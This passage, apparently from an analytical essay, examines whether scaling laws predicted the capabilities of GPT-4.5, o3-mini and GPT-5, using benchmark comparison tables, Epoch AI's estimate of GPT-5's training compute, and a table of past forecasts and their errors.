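Part of the disappointment with GPT-4.5 came from the choice of comparison. OpenAI had scaled training compute by about 100 times per full GPT generation, so a tenfold increase is half a generation when measured in doublings, as its name implied. GPT-4o had also already improved considerably on GPT-4 without being a larger model. On GPQA, Meta's comparison gives 41.4% for an early-2024 version of GPT-4 and 53.6% for GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 scored 71.4%. The total rise of 30 points is well above the 12 points per tenfold increase in compute in Denain's trend for GPQA Diamond. But GPT-4.5 added only 18 of those points over GPT-4o, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of the 18 came from scale.

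### Comparison with a small reasoning model

OpenAI's announcement compares GPT-4.5 with o3-mini, a smaller model trained to reason at length before it answers. According to tmychow, o3-mini was about 50 times cheaper to use. The last column below gives o3-mini's lead over GPT-4.5 as a multiple of GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o. Both leads are differences in ln(a/(1 − a)), where *a* is accuracy, the same scale that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used.

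| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini | Relative lead of o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% | +2.9 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% | +1.4 |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% | +0.6 |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% | −1.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% | −2.3 |
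| SWE-Lancer Diamond (paid freelance programming) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% | −3.0 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all six tests, as a forecaster would expect from a lower loss. The small model scored much higher than both on competition mathematics and bug fixing, but lower than both on factual recall. No single number, whether a loss or an amount of effective compute, can rank these models correctly on all six tests, since the order differs even between the two programming tests.

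The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because o3-mini also has a smaller base model, and smaller models store fewer facts. A fairer test would compare one base model before and after reasoning training. The table still shows that switching to a small reasoning model does not match the same number of doublings of pretraining compute on every task.

### GPT-5 with less training compute

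Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas every earlier GPT model had used more than its predecessor. This is an estimate, because OpenAI published neither model's training compute. GPT-5 still did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

Epoch AI's explanation depends on how little compute post-training used at first. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. If a model cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, tripling the pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training would cost another $4 million. Epoch AI argues that new reasoning methods made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining. By its rough estimate,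 these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute, so a $22 million model could match one that cost $202 million.

Epoch AI warns that the factor of ten comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks. The factor also covers only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5, because it ran more experiments. Developers can also use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and it isn't obvious whether the large model's compute should then count.

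Epoch AI says OpenAI didn't give GPT-4.5 the new post-training because the methods needed a lot of testing, which is slow and expensive on a very large model, and OpenAI faced strong competition and couldn't wait. The same pressures apparently affected other developers. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Over that time, the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, or more than 50-fold in total. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly outperform the best smaller ones.

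Ranking models by training compute would therefore have put GPT-5 behind GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute grows tenfold every four months, so it would rise from a hundredth of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months. After that, developers could increase it only by increasing the whole compute budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though it said shortages of good data or training environments might prevent this.

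### Whether the conversion held

One reading of the period since 2025 is that the conversion from loss to capability still works, but developers have added other inputs that it was never meant to include. The evidence is Chen's statement, GPT-4.5's gains over GPT-4o on every benchmark in the table, and the stable boundaries that Zhang and colleagues found on four of six benchmarks. However, Chen was speaking on launch day for the company selling the model, and gave no figures. The benchmark gains show that capability moved in the predicted direction, but don't test whether it moved by the predicted amount.

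The other reading is that the conversion from loss to capability never covered the abilities that now matter most. The successful forecasts were for loss on code, short programming problems that small models could sometimes solve, a school science test close to its ceiling, and averages over benchmarks from 2020. None was for competition mathematics, research or long software tasks. Post-training has also added most in those areas, and Zhang and colleagues' boundary for mathematics did move.

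The published evidence supports the first reading for the loss itself and probably for factual knowledge. For reasoning and long tasks it supports the second, at least as a description of what anyone has forecast successfully. Both can be true, because a base model may improve as forecast while its post-training determines most of the score. A model as large as GPT-4.5 with post-training as good as GPT-5's would help separate the two readings. If it beat GPT-5 by about as much as the extra pretraining implied, loss would still be a useful guide to finished models. If the margin was small, a forecaster would do better to track post-training. OpenAI has published no such comparison.

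In the table, "in advance" means that the forecaster recorded the forecast before the result was known.

| Forecast | Status | Inputs | Compute range crossed | Prediction and result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, loss on internal code | in advance | losses of smaller models | at least 10,000 times | final loss close to the curve | shown only in a chart |
| GPT-4, HumanEval in six groups of problems | in advance | pass rates of smaller models | at least 1,000 times | accurate on the 23 problems shown, too high on the easiest group; 15 hardest left out | shown only in a chart |
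| GPT-4, Hindsight Neglect | no forecast registered | scores of older models | not published | trend pointed down, GPT-4 scored close to 100% | wrong direction |
| Llama 3 405B, ARC Challenge | date not stated | small models and Llama 2 | 3,800 times for the loss, about 50 for the link | slightly too low | shown only in a chart |
| PaLM, average of benchmark categories | curves in advance, PaLM's loss inferred later | GPT-3 scores and losses | 8 times | on trend, with three categories below | no figure given |
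| PaLM 2, average of benchmark categories | reconstructed | GPT-3 and PaLM scores, leaked size | about 3 times PaLM | within the range of plausible compute | too uncertain to measure |
| GPT-4, average of four benchmarks | reconstructed | GPT-3 and PaLM scores, estimated compute | 8 times PaLM | on trend, with one above and two below | no figure given |
| BIG-Bench Hard, average score | reconstructed | scores of smaller models | 10 times | varied by model | 6 points |
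| BIG-Bench, single tasks | reconstructed | scores of smaller models | 10 times | varied by task | 18 points |
| GPT-4.5, overall performance | in advance according to OpenAI, unpublished | OpenAI's earlier models | about 10 times, unconfirmed | "the same returns" | unpublished |
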